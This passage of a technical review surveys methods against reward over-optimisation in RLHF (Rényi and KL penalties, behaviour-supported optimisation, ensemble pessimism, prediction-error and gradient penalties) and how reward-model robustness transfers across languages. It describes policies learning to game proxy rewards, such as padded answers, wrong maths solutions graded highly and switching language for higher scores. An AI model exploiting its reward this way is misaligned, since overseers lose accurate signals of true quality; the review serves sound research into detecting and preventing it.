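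As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of w. A power of w grows much faster than its logarithm, so a response that becomes a million times more likely adds far more to the Rényi divergence than to the KL divergence. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 nats to almost zero but increases the Rényi divergence of order 2 from 11.5 to 18.4.

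At order 2, a short argument shows why the reward cannot run away. The gain in average reward equals the average of (w − 1)(r − r̄) over the starting policy's responses, where r̄ is their average reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

(standard deviation of r) · √(average of (w − 1)²).

The average under the root equals e^D − 1, so a bound on D also bounds the gain if the starting rewards have finite variance. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove similar bounds for rewards whose tails shrink like exp(−t^θ), including the heavy-tailed case θ < 1.

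The best policy also changes shape. Under a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. At order 2, the policy drops every response below some reward level and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it, so a response two points above the level gets only twice the weight of one a point above. Best-of-n sampling has a built-in safeguard, since it can make a response at most n times as likely as before. For tails of this kind, the average reward then grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ).

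These results limit how far the proxy reward can inflate, but they do not guarantee better responses. Common open reward models looked light-tailed, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. The gold score then followed the proxy score erratically under the KL penalty and more steadily under higher-order Rényi penalties. This supports the mechanism, but it gives developers little reason to switch from the KL penalty unless their own rewards have heavy tails.

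### Staying where the reward model has data

Distance from the starting policy, by any measure, is only a rough guide to where a reward model is reliable. A KL penalty discourages responses that the starting policy rarely produces, even though some of them may be common in the comparison data used to train the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to keep the policy within that training data instead.

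Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), works token by token. Let b(a|s) be the probability that token a follows the text s in the comparison data. A token is supported if b(a|s) is above zero. Reinforcement learning relies on an estimate of value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the policy can expect after adding token a to the text s. BSPO changes the target for this estimate:

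Q(s, a) = the usual target if b(a|s) > 0, and the lowest possible value otherwise.

Once the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, the values of supported tokens are exactly what they would have been without the rule. Ensemble penalties lack this property because they lower the scores of even familiar responses when the members disagree. Dai and colleagues prove that, if the values are exact, the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

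The method estimates b by keeping the language-model head beside the reward head and training both, much as GRM does. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so in practice the rule needs a cutoff.

The method assumes that a reward model misjudges responses that contain unsupported tokens. Dai and colleagues tested this by pairing responses that policies wrote during training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy and gold models agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the new response contained only supported tokens, about as often as on held-out test data. Agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance, when the new response contained unsupported tokens.

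In the main experiment, the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on them. They optimised a 7-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. With all three, BSPO's gold score kept rising along with the proxy score and ended higher than any alternative's. The alternatives included PPO with and without a KL penalty, a method that caps the proxy reward, and four-member ensembles using the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules. Most of the alternatives over-optimised.

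In the runs that over-optimised, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply. Under BSPO it stayed low, even at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already started to get worse. The proxies used the combined loss, so BSPO's advantage over PPO is in addition to any protection that loss gives.

A token-level rule can miss a false statement in ordinary words, because the statement may contain only supported tokens. The policy can therefore still learn to write confident errors that the reward model scores highly.

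Another problem, which Dai and colleagues leave to future work, is that the comparison data may contain nothing like any possible response to some prompts. If all the comparisons are in English, a strict rule could mark most of the tokens in any Korean answer as unsupported, and training would not favour good answers over bad ones.

### One formula behind the ensemble rules

BSPO treats support as binary, while an ensemble gives a graded measure of uncertainty. The mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules all convert this measure into a reward, and Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula.

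They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p. For an ensemble, p can simply give each member's score equal weight. An imagined adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to make the average reward lower, but must pay β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

R = min over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q, p)].

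To solve this, let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q\* be the distribution that gives each score the weight p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence shows that, for every Q,

average of r under Q + β · KL(Q, p) = −β log Z + β · KL(Q, Q\*).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q\*. The minimum is therefore

R = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E stands for the average under p.

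When β is very large, changing the distribution costs the adversary so much that Q stays at p, and R is the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and R is the worst case. In between, R expands into a series:

R = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

Stopping after the variance gives the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if the reward follows a bell curve.

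The next table applies the formula to response B from the earlier example, which the three members scored 6, 5 and 1, and compares it with response A, which they all scored 3.

| β | Adversary's weight on the score of 1 | Exact R for B | Mean − variance/(2β) for B | Choice by exact R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 99.9% | 1.55 | −0.67 | A |
| 1 | 97.6% | 2.07 | 1.67 | A |
| 10 | 43.9% | 3.76 | 3.77 | B |

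The choice flips at a β of about 2.45. At β = 0.5, the shortened formula gives B a reward of −0.67, which is lower than any member's score. No weighted average of the three scores could be that low, so a strong variance penalty can be more pessimistic than taking the lowest score.

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy. Loosening that penalty therefore also discounts uncertain scores more heavily, which is sensible. They point out, however, that the two weights serve different purposes and need not be equal.

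Probability theory alone does not justify pessimism here. The same paper averages over the uncertainty without an adversary and derives a formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)]. At β = 1 this formula gives B a reward of 5.22, so uncertainty makes the response more attractive. The cautious version needs a separate justification, which is that optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high.

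The paper contains no experiments. The formula is also hard to use well with small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71% of its true value, and applying the exact formula to a handful of scores tends to give a reward that is too high. Hahami and colleagues recommend the shortened version as the default, although it tends to overshoot when β is small. Neither version can correct an error that all the members share, whatever the value of β.

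### Measuring unfamiliarity with one reward model

A single reward model can supply a cautious estimate too, if its hidden states reveal how unusual a response is. Suppose the right weights for a linear head differ from the learned weights w by an unknown amount of limited size. For a response with hidden state h, the lowest score consistent with that is

w · h − c · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

where Σ records how hidden states vary across the starting model's responses, and c sets the limit. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a policy objective of this kind. If hidden states typically vary by 1 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a unit step in the rarer direction costs ten times as much. The full method measures h from a reference point, so that the penalty reflects how far a response departs from typical ones.

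Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, let a second network judge what is typical. It learns to predict the hidden state at one layer of the reward model, using only ordinary responses from the policy. On an unusual response its prediction should be poor, and the size of the error becomes the penalty:

cautious score = reward − λ · (squared prediction error).

Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such errors as a bonus for exploring new situations. Yu and colleagues use them as a penalty instead, hence the title. The predictor needs prompts but no human labels, and scoring a response takes about as much extra computation as a second pass through the reward model.

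They tested the method using best-of-n sampling, with n up to 512, on problems with known answers, so the results do not depend on a gold model. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then used it unchanged on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. This is an unusually clear test of whether a defence learned in one domain works in another.

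The table shows percentage accuracy at the best n before the arrow and at n = 512 after it.

| What selects the response | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, combining the reward model's score with the penalty worked best, and performance fell little at large n. On the other two sets, selecting responses without the reward model worked better than using it. The reward model was so misleading on BIG-Bench Hard that choosing the response it scored highest out of 512 gave the right answer 1.7% of the time. Combining its score with the penalty there halved the accuracy that the penalty reached alone.

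So the unfamiliarity measure transferred to new domains, but the weighting did not. Yu and colleagues say that a less reliable reward model calls for a larger λ. To set λ, a developer would have to know how unreliable the reward model is in the new domain, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

The penalty favours responses that most resemble the policy's usual answers to school mathematics. In one published example, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th, apparently because the answer was not in the required format. In another, a short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from rewarding correct formatting rather than recognising sound reasoning. A preference for typical responses also cannot, on its own, identify unusually good ones, which is the purpose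 of a reward model.

On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2% with the reward alone, 80.2% when the penalty made up 60% of the combined score, and 81.0% when it made up 80%, so the weight did not need fine tuning there. Training the predictor to match a random network instead of the reward model gave at best 74.9%. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of smaller ones but gave lower final accuracy, presumably because they also predicted the unusual responses well.

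Yu and colleagues contrast their penalty with an earlier best-of-n method that limits the chi-squared divergence, which determines the Rényi divergence of order 2. That method prevented the decline at large n but rarely beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. A penalty on each response can be more selective than a limit on the whole distribution. The evidence comes from a single small policy and mainly one reward model, and best-of-512 moves the policy only about 5.2 nats. It remains untested whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning would learn to write responses that exploit both the predictor and the reward model.

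### Giving doubtful scores less influence

An objective can also account for uncertainty by reducing how much the policy learns from an uncertain score, instead of lowering the score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does this for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that compares several responses to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so one inflated score can distort the rest. In the paper's example, a padded answer to a request for a brief tip scores 20 and a concise, useful answer scores 8. The group mean is 9, so training pushes the policy towards the padded answer (weight 1.66) and slightly away from the useful one (weight −0.15).

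The proposed reward model predicts a range for each score. A technique called conformal prediction sets the width of the ranges, using held-out examples, so that about 90% of true ratings fall inside. The method then multiplies each response's weight by

S / (S + N),

where S is the estimated variance of real differences within the group and N is the noise implied by the width of that response's range. If N is nine times S, the response keeps a tenth of its influence. Strictly, this is something milder than pessimism, because an uncertain low score loses influence as well as an uncertain high one.

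The range does help identify reliable predictions. On the half of responses with the narrowest ranges, the predictions explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variance in ratings on three datasets. The best competing methods explained 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% on the halves they were most confident about, and a model without uncertainty estimates explained 35.7%, 56.3% and 85.0% on random halves.

The abstract also claims less reward hacking, but the published experiments only predict ratings and don't train a policy. This gap is serious because the coverage guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, and optimising a policy changes that distribution. The paper lists severe distribution shift as an open problem.

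Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do without any estimate of uncertainty. They argue that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy makes the reward collapse, whereas real quality varies more smoothly. Their objective is

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²,

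which steers training towards flatter regions. The extra calculation raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

With a 3-billion-parameter policy, gradient regularisation won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, while a tuned KL penalty won 52.8% and using neither won 44.2%. The advantage was only 1.6 percentage points for the two smaller policies. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results, so human judges might find a different gap.

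A test on GSM8K gives firmer evidence because the answers can be checked. A small language model that had the correct answers graded the solutions, and its grades supplied the reward. Without regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to get high grades for wrong solutions, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. True accuracy reached 55.5% with the KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

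Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent training recipes have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics with checkable answers. Their results suggest that something should replace the penalty when the reward comes from a model. Periodically resetting the penalty's reference point to the current policy also helped in some cases. It raised the win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, but made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.0% against 82.5%).

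Their theory assumes continuous, normally distributed actions, an assumption that text does not meet, and they warn that the method might favour a region that is flat but wrong. The biases that survived in ensembles could create such regions. For example, a reward model that overrates every list by a point creates a broad plateau rather than a sharp peak, so the gradient penalty may do nothing to keep the policy away from it.

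### Whether caution can backfire

All these methods assume that more caution does not harm safety. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter policy on fixed preference pairs, with three levels of the coefficient that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. They then trained each version further against the average score of three reward models and measured its true accuracy on GSM8K.

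Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by the gap between the proxy reward and true accuracy, each divided by its starting value. They add up this gap over training, counting only the periods when it is positive. The total was 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism, 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest. In their explanation, a conservative policy produces less varied responses, which makes the reward models disagree more, and further training exploits that disagreement.

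This would matter a good deal if it held up, because many developers train on fixed data first and then against a reward model. But the evidence is weak. Three totals would be in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper gives no margin of error for any of them. The gap was also negative for most of the training, so the totals leave out most of what happened. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million. A ratio of that size almost certainly comes from dividing by a starting value near zero, which makes the measure very unstable.

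The evidence for the explanation is also weak. The entropy of the responses, a measure of their variety, was almost identical at all three levels of conservatism (0.81 to 0.82). More conservative policies wrote responses closer to the reward models' training data, not further from it. The paper's central proposition states that entropy falls as conservatism rises, but the proof in the appendix gives the opposite sign. Disagreement among the reward models did increase, from 1.80 to 2.09, but most of that rise came between the lowest and middle levels, where the damage hardly changed.

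The design is also confounded because the same coefficient set the strength of the penalty in the later training, so the most conservative policy was more tightly constrained in both stages. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the first stage caused the damage. A better test would start from policies with different levels of conservatism, give them all the same later penalty, and repeat each run several times. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests across more settings, models and tasks before anyone generalises the finding.

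## What it means for robustness to transfer

Nearly all the experiments so far have been in English, but developers use reward models on prompts in many languages. A claim that a defence still works in Korean can mean four things, and one can be true while another is false.

Transfer can mean that the reward model still ranks correctly, giving the better of two Korean answers the higher score. Ranking is the easiest of the four to test, and *M-RewardBench* (2024) found that average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. Transfer can also mean that an answer and a faithful translation of it score about the same. A reward model could rank every pair correctly in both languages and still score each Korean answer three points higher than its translation.

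The claim may instead be that signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble or a wide predicted range, still identify the answers whose scores are wrong. Greater uncertainty in Korean overall is not enough, because if the members disagree equally about every Korean answer, penalising disagreement lowers all the scores by the same amount and doesn't change which answers the policy learns to prefer.

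Transfer of robustness can also mean that optimising against the score still improves true quality, which is the purpose of these defences. Testing this takes a lot of work. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, needed more than 500,000 scored responses to measure over-optimisation for one reward model on 500 mathematics problems. Ranking accuracy is much easier to measure, so researchers often have to rely on it instead.

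### Comparing gains

A good result in the new language does not by itself show that a defence transferred, because a strong multilingual backbone might have done equally well without one. The quantity to compare is the robustness gain,

gain = defended result − undefended result,

where both reward models have the same backbone and training data. The gain transfers if it is about as large in the new language or domain as in the old one. The table gives an invented example, with ranking accuracy in per cent.

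| | English | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80 | 79 | 60 |
| Defended | 85 | 80 | 66 |
| Gain | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The defended model's accuracy falls only from 85% in English to 80% in Korean. But the undefended model's accuracy hardly falls, so the defence adds only a fifth as much in Korean as it does in English. In Yoruba, both models perform poorly, though the defence adds slightly more than it does in English.

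By this measure, GRM's gain grew when the domain changed, from 1.1 points on familiar data to 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. The small gain from batch-wise centring on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model transferred almost fully to new response writers, even though both reward models got worse.

Each gain is noisy because it is the difference between two measured accuracies, and the change in gain is noisier still because it combines four. If each accuracy in the table came from its own 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the change in gain would be about 2.5 points. The fall from 5 to 1 would then be only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same comparisons usually reduces the noise, because an unusually hard set affects them both.

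### Why training leaves the level free

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so it stays the same if any amount c(x) is added to the scores of all responses to prompt x. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove that adding c(x) also leaves pairwise accuracy and the ranking within every prompt unchanged. They point out that c can depend on anything the responses to a prompt have in common. Language is one such thing. If Korean answers are only compared with other Korean answers, a reward model can score all Korean text three points higher without changing its loss. More Korean comparisons of this kind could improve its ranking in Korean, but they would not train it to remove the offset.

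Training on ratings is different. If h is a response's rating, the average squared error over the responses to one prompt splits into

(variance of r − h) + (mean r − mean h)².

The second part penalises an offset, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not. But this penalty can only help in languages that have ratings, and only if raters in different languages use the scale in the same way.

Whether an offset does harm depends on how the developer uses the scores.

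| Use of the scores | Does adding c(x) change the outcome? |
|---|---|
| Ranking the responses to one prompt, including best-of-n | No |
| The best policy under a KL penalty | No |
| One acceptance threshold for all prompts | Yes |
| Picking the best responses from a pool of many prompts | Yes |
| Comparing average scores between languages | Yes |

Suppose a good and a bad English answer score 2 and −1, and their Korean translations score 5 and 2. The ranking is right in both languages, but a threshold of 1 rejects the bad English answer and accepts the bad Korean one. Such offsets exist in practice. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that acceptance rates under a single threshold could differ by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

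*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the result for the KL penalty. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by exp(c(x)/λ), and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels this factor. The proof covers the best policy, not how training reaches it, so an offset could still make training noisier if the algorithm does not subtract an estimate of each prompt's average reward.

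The cancellation also requires every response to a prompt to have the same offset. If the policy can choose which language to answer in, a Korean response scores three points higher than an equally good English one. With λ at 0.5, the best policy would multiply the odds of the Korean response over the English one by about 400. Zhou and colleagues suggest that policies could learn to gain reward by switching language.

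Differences in offset between ensemble members can change which response the cautious rules choose, even among responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on individual ratings do not have this problem.

A change in the spacing of scores is a separate problem. If the gaps between Korean answers were half as wide as those between equivalent English ones, the ranking would stay the same, but the KL penalty would effectively be twice as strong. At λ = 0.5, an answer that should lead by one point would become 2.7 times as likely instead of 7.4 times.

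### How much of the score is offset

Offsets between prompts are large even without a change of language. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness, almost none of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the same validation responses with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and between 34% and 64% of the variation in scores lay between prompts. Three of the six were trained on ratings, with a loss that penalises offsets, but their scores still varied this much between prompts.

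For each model, the researchers set a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer dataset. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the responses in the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Some of that rise may reflect better responses, since the two datasets differ in who wrote and rated them.

They also tested whether training can make scores more comparable, by training versions of Qwen3 on groups of four rated responses with the two-part squared error above. One version kept the part that matches each prompt's mean score to its mean rating, and another dropped it. They then pooled the responses to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores.

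At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the mean term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the pool had a mean rating 0.118 points lower on the scale from 0 to 4. The 0.6-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal. A developer who chose between the two versions by ranking accuracy would therefore pick the one that is worse at selecting responses from the pool.

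The obvious fix is to subtract each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses to that prompt. This doesn't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six released models. Before the subtraction, the selected responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this, so much of the variation between prompts was useful. Subtracting each language's average could likewise make selection worse by removing real differences in quality along with the offset.

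Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not compare languages, and a preliminary experiment found no difference between policies fine-tuned on the two kinds of selection.

### Does ranking accuracy predict over-optimisation?

A developer moving to a new language may have only ranking accuracy to judge a reward model by. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find out what ranking accuracy predicts. They trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, each with a different share of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they measured the gold reward gained by optimising against the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising against the gold model itself.

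Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies of similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The ten models differed mainly in how much random label noise they were trained on. The correlations may be lower for reward models that differ in backbone and data, because those can go wrong in more ways.

The researchers also checked whether accuracy in one domain predicts the outcome in another. For best-of-n sampling on mathematics, the outcome had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, code or safety. Other domains were more alike, and accuracy on hard chat prompts predicted outcomes on safety prompts about as well as safety accuracy did (0.71 against 0.69). Under PPO, nothing predicted the mathematics outcome well, and even accuracy on mathematics had a correlation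 of only 0.15 with it.

Kim and colleagues asked which kind of accuracy test works best. They measured over-optimisation by fitting the best-of-n curve from 2022 to both the gold and proxy rewards and computing

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve).

In the earlier worked case, the gold score was d(1 − 0.25d). If the proxy score rises as d, γ is 0.5 when the gold score peaks at d = 2, and 2 when the gold score returns to zero at d = 4. γ is above zero even while true quality is improving, so it measures how far the proxy overstates progress and not only whether quality falls.

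They computed γ for 14 open reward models on mathematics, using the correctness of the selected answer as the true reward. They compared γ with the models' accuracy on 16 test designs. The table shows the share of the variation in γ that accuracy explained (r²) for four of the designs.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
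| One, written by a person | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| One, the person's solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.94 |

The top row is RewardBench's design for mathematics. Rewriting the human solution made a large difference because people skip steps. Their solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could distinguish a human solution from a machine's by style, without checking the mathematics. In the bottom row, a reward model gets credit only if it scores all three correct solutions above all three wrong ones.

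γ itself predicted the results of PPO fairly well, with r² above 0.7. Its closer match with best-of-64 results is less impressive, since γ also comes from best-of-n sampling, partly on the same problems. Nor did the tests that matched γ most closely give the best predictions of PPO. One with an r² near 0.9 for γ reached 0.74 for PPO, while another test exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark simply to match γ.

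More recent results also show that accuracy predicts policy performance poorly when the reward models are close in quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models, all matched to the policy, with accuracies on its benchmark from 55.5% to 68.5%. The policies trained with them using PPO scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best policy. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that generate a rationale before giving a judgement. Their accuracy correlated at 0.37 with results after RLHF, while a score that also checked the rationale correlated at 0.95. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range weakens almost any correlation.

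Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some don't harm the policy during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights errors by the harm they are expected to do. This weighting usually improved the prediction, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Errors among the highest scores

Best-of-n sampling depends mostly on a part of the score range that contributes little to average accuracy. Let u again be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given one, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that position. Since the winner's u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, the average quality of the selected response is

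V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · nuⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1.

In best-of-64 sampling, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. Suppose, as an invented example, that a response's quality equals its score's percentile rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the lowest 99% of scores and is zero for the top 1%. The scores can misrank only pairs that include a top-1% response, so ranking accuracy is 98%. The average quality is 0.49 for a single draw, 0.81 for the best of 10, 0.51 for the best of 64 and 0.006 for the best of 512.

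Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that V(n) can fall only if Q turns downward somewhere. They looked for such a downturn in public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. With three of the reward models, selecting by score was worse than picking at random, and correctness fell by 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points. None of these models had the same problem in mathematics, science, general knowledge or instruction following, so their robustness to optimisation on those four tasks did not transfer to code generation.

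Low ranking accuracy was nonetheless a good warning sign here. Gui and colleagues split the data in half, chose a limit on n using one half and checked on the other whether it helped. When a case where the limit clearly helped was paired with one where it did not, accuracy was lower in the first case 97.2% of the time. A statistic built from the top scores picked out the right case 98.3% of the time, and the difference could be chance. The limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 cases, and 32 responses allow only mild optimisation. Still, accuracy was measured on the same tasks and the same policies' responses as the outcome, unlike the tests that predicted badly in the studies by Wen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues.

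### Accuracy when preferences vary

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests another kind of shift, in which the best answer depends on what the user wants. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, each paired with a prompt that makes it the best choice. For instance, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers calls for a casual one.

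The best of 24 reward model configurations, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to rank the candidates, picked the right response out of four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best conventional reward model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 49.16%. Its errors evidently cluster on particular prompts, because its pairwise accuracy of 69.97% would have produced a score of only 34% if its three comparisons per prompt were independent.

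The two models also had almost equal pairwise accuracy, but they differed in stability. When Zhou and Li reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, the conventional model ranked the four responses identically across all three wordings 58% of the time, while the prompted Qwen model did so only 16% of the time. Reward models with similar accuracy can therefore react very differently to a small shift in the input, and translation is a larger shift than paraphrase. The benchmark is entirely in English, and Zhou and Li did not train policies, so its low scores do not measure over-optimisation.

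*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies for multilingual prompts, running GRPO from the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on *M-RewardBench* explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. The comparison used the trained policies' performance, not its rise and fall during training, so a weak policy may have gained little from the start instead of getting worse through over-optimisation.

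## Ranking accuracy in languages the reward model was not trained on

Researchers have studied ranking more than any other part of the transfer question. Reward models trained only on English comparisons usually rank answers in other languages much better than chance, though less accurately than they rank English ones. None of the experiments compares a defended reward model with an undefended one, so although they can support an argument that a defence should carry over to a new language, they don't test whether it does.

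### One language's reward model, another language's policy

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in one language and used them to optimise policies in another. They had human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and human comparisons for open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. They optimised the summarisation policies by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and the dialogue policies mainly by best-of-n. A judge then compared each policy's outputs before and after optimisation, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

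In summarisation, pairing a policy with a reward model trained in another language helped in most cases. Across the 30 such pairs, best-of-n won 58.8% of comparisons on average, with Google's PaLM 2 as judge. Human judges evaluated fewer pairs and preferred the optimised output more than 70% of the time in the most successful cases. Translating the ratings into the policy's language and training a new reward model on them did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

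Sometimes a reward model from another language beat one trained in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suggest that the mismatch acts as a kind of regularisation. A reward model trained on Spanish ratings may give higher scores to particular Spanish words, and a Spanish policy can learn to use them. The same policy has little chance to exploit an English reward model's bias towards particular English words, because it rarely writes English. To test this, they tried to predict the reward models' scores from word counts alone. The counts explained 65% of the variation when the reward model and the text shared a language, and 63% when they didn't. The difference is consistent with their explanation but too small to be strong evidence for it.

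Ranking accuracy did not predict these results well. Some dialogue reward models ranked responses less accurately than a rule based only on length. The Vietnamese summarisation model was about as accurate on Vietnamese as always guessing the more common rating, yet it steered policies successfully. Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages for each target language by accuracy and by win rate, and the two rankings had an average Kendall's τ of only 0.1. People agree on only about two-thirds of such judgements, which limits how informative an accuracy figure can be.

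They also report no over-optimisation, because the policies' win rates had no clear relationship with their KL divergence. But each point in that comparison is a finished policy for a different pair of languages. To see quality rising and then falling, they would have had to measure one policy repeatedly as it moved away from its starting point.

### English comparisons against translated ones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They assembled about 86,000 English comparisons, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They then tested all the models on translations of RewardBench. In the table, the figure before each arrow is the percentage accuracy of models trained on comparisons translated into the test language,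 and the figure after it is the accuracy of models trained on the English originals.

| Test language | Llama-3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 → 79.3 | 75.5 → 78.1 | 81.0 → 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 → 79.0 | 75.8 → 79.0 | 79.1 → 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 → 71.6 | 68.5 → 72.8 | 72.7 → 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 → 70.2 | 69.4 → 72.2 | 69.6 → 70.7 |

At 3 billion parameters, English training won in all four languages. Hong and colleagues call English a lingua franca for reward models, but the 7-billion-parameter results support that description less. At that size, the average lead was 0.4 points, and the model trained on Spanish translations was the most accurate across the four languages (77.0%, against 76.0% for English).

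The averages also obscure a serious failure on Chinese chat comparisons, where English training lowered accuracy by 14.0 points with the Llama backbone and 11.1 with the small Qwen one. The Chinese average still rose because accuracy on reasoning increased by 26.7 and 16.9 points, respectively. Without the reasoning category, English training would have lowered the Chinese average on both backbones.

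A larger model did not fix this. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on English got 55.0% of Chinese chat comparisons right, compared with 67.9% for the model trained on Chinese and more than 70% for those trained on Spanish, Italian or Korean. A developer who used the overall averages to choose a reward model for a Chinese chatbot would have preferred the English-trained model to the Chinese-trained one, even though it was the least accurate of the five on Chinese chat.

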